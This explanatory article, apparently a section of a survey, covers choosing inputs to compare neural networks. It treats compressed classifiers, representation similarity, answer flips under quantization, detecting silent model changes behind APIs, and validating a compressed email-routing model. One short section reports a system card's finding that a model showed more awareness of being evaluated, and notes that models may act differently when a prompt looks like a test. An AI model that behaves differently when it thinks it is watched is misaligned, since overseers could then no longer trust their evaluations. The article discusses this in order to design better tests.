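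On the ordinary test digits alone, however, the ordinary classifiers matched people better than the generative one did. Among seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, a partly generative network likewise did best on 420 controversial images and 60 natural ones combined, but a network first trained on ImageNet did best on the natural images alone. In both experiments about 88% of the images were controversial, so the overall ranking mostly reflects performance on those, and a different mix could have produced a different winner.

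### What a successful search proves

A search for inputs on which two networks disagree nearly always finds some. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* that a CIFAR-10 classifier and its compressed version gave different top answers on only 62 of 10,000 test images. They built a search that alters an image step by step until a classifier and its compressed version disagree. Across 21 pairs of classifiers, it succeeded from every starting image they tried, after an average of about 25 queries.

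Any of the 21 compressed classifiers could still be fit for use despite this result. Even a slight shift in a decision boundary creates some inputs on which two networks disagree, and the search can find them. Two good networks trained from different seeds would fail the same test. The existence of a disagreement is therefore almost no evidence that a compressed classifier is unfit, and a tester needs some other measure to judge it.

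One option is to ask which network is right, as Golan and colleagues did using controversial images, on which the two networks disagree. At least one network must be wrong about each image, and people's answers show which. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) describes such images as a magnifying glass for the differences between models, and uses accuracy on them only to rank models, not to grade them in absolute terms. In simulations where one of the candidate models had produced the data, controversial images identified that model more accurately than randomly chosen images did.

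A tester can also measure how much searching it takes to find inputs on which two networks differ. Tian and colleagues showed that their search could help distinguish compressed classifiers with nearly equal accuracy by indicating how likely each was to behave differently from the original. The tester needs a baseline for this measurement, such as the same search run on a pair of networks whose differences the tester already accepts.

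A tester can also limit the search to real photographs instead of constructing new images. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) searches a large unlabelled collection for the photographs on which classifiers disagree most. People have to label only the selected photographs, so the collection can be very large.

A failed search proves less than a successful one, because a search can miss disagreements that exist. Wang and Simoncelli warn that their procedure can get stuck before it reaches the most revealing images. On ImageNet, Tian and colleagues' search always succeeded, while an earlier one succeeded from only about 20% of starting images. Someone who had used only the earlier search might have concluded that many of those images had no disagreement near them.

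### Comparing internal representations

Comparing networks by their internal activity still requires choosing inputs, because that activity is a response to inputs.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of how similarly two networks represent a set of images. For each network, it measures which images produce similar activity. It then scores how well the two networks' patterns match, with 1 for a perfect match. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets. This gives a list of 2,016 similarities for each dataset, and the study measured the correlation between the lists for every two datasets.

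The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. At that average, similarities on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in similarities on the other. Pairs of models that are relatively alike on one dataset therefore tend to be relatively alike on another, but with many exceptions. The correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of similarity, so every pair could look much less alike on the second dataset and the correlation could still be just as high.

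Consistency depended mostly on how the models were trained. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest for supervised models, especially when they were compared with models trained on images and captions together. Similarities measured on aircraft photographs and some medical images matched those from few other datasets. The dataset also affects how similarity relates to performance. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations, while on datasets limited to one subject, accurate models nearly always had similar ones.

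A more direct test of compatibility, called stitching, is to join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. Researchers freeze both halves, put a simple layer between them, and train only that layer until the combined network classifies as well as it can. If accuracy is high, they infer that the two networks represent images in similar ways.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, show that this inference can fail. They joined layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. With the usual training method, the measurements showed this for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer. Distant layers often appeared as compatible as identical ones.

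The reason seems to be that the joining layer learns to produce unusual activity that still leads to the correct label. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise a layer's normal input activity, and in most cases the detectors could completely separate the stitched activity from it. The second half of the combined network was therefore receiving off-distribution inputs, even though the images came from the ordinary test set. When the researchers instead fitted the joining layer to reproduce the normal activity, every layer was most similar to itself. High accuracy after ordinary stitching is therefore poor evidence of similarity, but low accuracy is still good evidence of a difference.

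Two networks can also have the same internal activity on every probe image but respond differently to small changes. Suppose a layer in one network computes x₁ and the corresponding layer in another computes x₁ + 5x₂. If x₂ is zero in every probe image, the two layers give identical outputs on those images, but raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the second layer's output by 0.5 and leaves the first's unchanged. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) propose comparing networks by their sensitivity to small changes. Their score requires specifying both the images and the changes, and they point out that choosing other changes means asking a different scientific question.

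### Language models whose answers change while accuracy holds

Choosing inputs is harder for language models, because their training text is very broad and developers mostly don't disclose it. An outside tester can't draw held-out text from the same source, or be sure that a benchmark question was absent from training. *Model-diff* (2024) tries to avoid the need for an outside dataset. It uses the two models' own output distributions to find representative inputs, then estimates how many of those inputs the models agree and disagree on. More often, testers compare models' accuracy on public benchmarks.

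Many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy barely does. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with their quantized versions on seven benchmarks. Accuracy differed by 0 to 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips.

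*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the flip rate is the sum of changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them. If 60 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point, but 11% of the answers have flipped. The flip rate still understates the disagreement because it leaves out changes from one wrong option to another. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, counting these changes would raise Dutta and colleagues' figures by 43%.

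Quantization changes about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is surprising for four-option questions, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer is right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the top two options. Quantization shifts the probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with a small margin, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

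The margin also explains why the choice of benchmark matters. With the same 4-bit method, the flip rate was 8–16% on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. A developer who used only easy questions would have thought the quantized models were much closer to the originals. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers in open-ended conversation, so the flips indicated a problem that the accuracy scores had not shown.

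Rounding differences can flip an answer even without quantization, when the same model runs on different software or in a different batch. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips in excess of those caused by such changes. Without this correction, a tester could blame compression for differences that also appear between two runs of the original model. Later work offers a way to estimate flips from probabilities. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) mentions a study of 802 compressed or altered copies of 19 models that related the share of changed top answers to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities.

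### Testing which model an API serves

Many people use language models through an API, a service that runs the model on the provider's computers and returns its output. The provider may quantize or fine-tune the model without telling users, who see only the text it returns. Because the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, two answers to the same prompt can differ even if the model has not changed. To detect a change, users therefore have to compare distributions of answers.

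Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In their version, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The discrepancy is

average similarity within sample P + average similarity within sample Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

Suppose the answers are single words. The reference model says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and the API says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two API answers match with probability 0.52, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.56. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08, and it would be zero if the percentages were the same. To judge whether an observed discrepancy is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle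 the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled discrepancy is at least as large.

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models that watermark their text with a statistical pattern the provider can recognise. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model, so a pass doesn't prove that two models are identical.

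They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from one company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

The result depended on the prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed when asked to continue Wikipedia passages, but failed on coding problems and on chat. Overall, coding and chat prompts exposed more differences than Wikipedia prompts did. Gao and colleagues suggest that coding and chat are more sensitive to changes such as quantization. The coding and chat answers were also up to five times as long, which may explain part of the difference.

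Prompts unrelated to a change can still reveal it. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code, their test detected the change on Wikipedia prompts more than half the time, even after a single pass through the new data. But a test could miss a change that affects only certain prompts. If a change affects 5% of the prompts a user might send, 25 prompts chosen at random will miss it entirely 28% of the time. A tester can reduce that chance by using more prompts, but not by collecting more answers to each one, though extra answers do help to detect small changes.

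Other tests use the reference model's probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and co-authors that takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It ranks the API's answer among the local ones by the probability the local copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) choose prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. If two tokens have equal logits, dividing the logits by a temperature leaves each with a probability of 50%. At a temperature of 0.001, raising one logit by 0.01 increases that token's probability to 99.995%. If one token is already ahead by 2, the same change has no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes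 to the weights become easier to detect on tied prompts and harder to detect on others.

To find tied prompts, the researchers send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. For most services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The resulting test cost about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the output text. It works well for detecting that something has changed, but not for deciding whether the change matters, because a provider could alter the answers to nearly all tied prompts without affecting most users.

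### Prompts that look like tests

Benchmark questions often look different from real requests, and that difference can change how a model behaves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

So two models could agree on every prompt that looks like a test and still differ in use. Collecting more such prompts would not help, because real requests may be so different that agreement on the test prompts puts no useful limit on how often the models disagree in use. A tester can reduce the problem by using real requests, with the users' permission, or by writing each task both as an exam question and as an ordinary request, then checking whether the models agree equally often on both versions.

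### Choosing probes for a compressed model

Suppose a company uses a language model to send customers' emails to one of eight departments, and wants to replace it with a 4-bit copy. The company will accept the copy if it sends at most 1% of emails to a different department than the original does. That limit applies to real emails, so the main probe set should be a random sample of recent ones, excluding any used to tune the compression.

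The company draws 5,000 emails, and the two models choose different departments for 30 of them, or 0.6%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between about 0.4% and 0.9%, which is within the limit. When the company runs the original model a second time, its answer changes on five emails, so compression probably accounts for about 25 of the 30.

To find out whether the copy is less accurate, people need to check only those 30 emails. The models gave the same answer on all the others, so they were both right or both wrong. If the original was right on 14, the copy on 10 and neither on 6, the copy's accuracy is lower by 4 in 5,000, or 0.08 percentage points.

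The networks could still disagree too often on one group of emails. If 250 of the emails are in Spanish and 12 of the disagreements are among them, the disagreement rate is 4.8% for Spanish and 0.4% for the rest. Twelve cases give only a rough estimate, but even the low end of the plausible range for Spanish, about 2.5%, is above the company's limit. The company should collect more Spanish emails before it decides, particularly if it plans to expand in Spain.

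The original model's margins help show which disagreements were close calls. Suppose 400 emails had a margin below 0.1, and 24 of the 30 disagreements were among them. Many of those emails might reasonably go to either department. The company should read the other six disagreements first, because compression changed the answer even though the original model had a clear preference. The disagreement rate among the 400 close calls is 6%, and the company shouldn't report it as the rate for all emails.

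Some errors matter much more than others. If an email about a dangerous product goes to the billing department, someone could get hurt. The sample might contain only 20 such emails, and agreement on all 20 would show only that the models disagree on fewer than about 14% of emails of this kind. The company could instead test the models on 1,000 past emails about dangerous products. If the models agreed on all of them, that limit would fall to about 0.3%.

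The company could then reword those emails automatically, adding typing errors or moving the warning to the end, and search for versions that the 4-bit copy sends elsewhere. It will probably find some. To interpret them, it could run the same search on an 8-bit copy that it has already used without trouble, and check whether the 4-bit copy fails sooner or on more plausible emails.

This plan uses random tokens only as a quick check that the software has loaded the same weights correctly on two machines, because the company doesn't care which department receives a meaningless email.

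None of these probes covers emails about future products. To check those, the company can keep the original model running alongside the copy for the first few weeks and compare their answers on live emails. If the models start to disagree much more often after a product launch, the company can send the affected emails back to the original model while it investigates.
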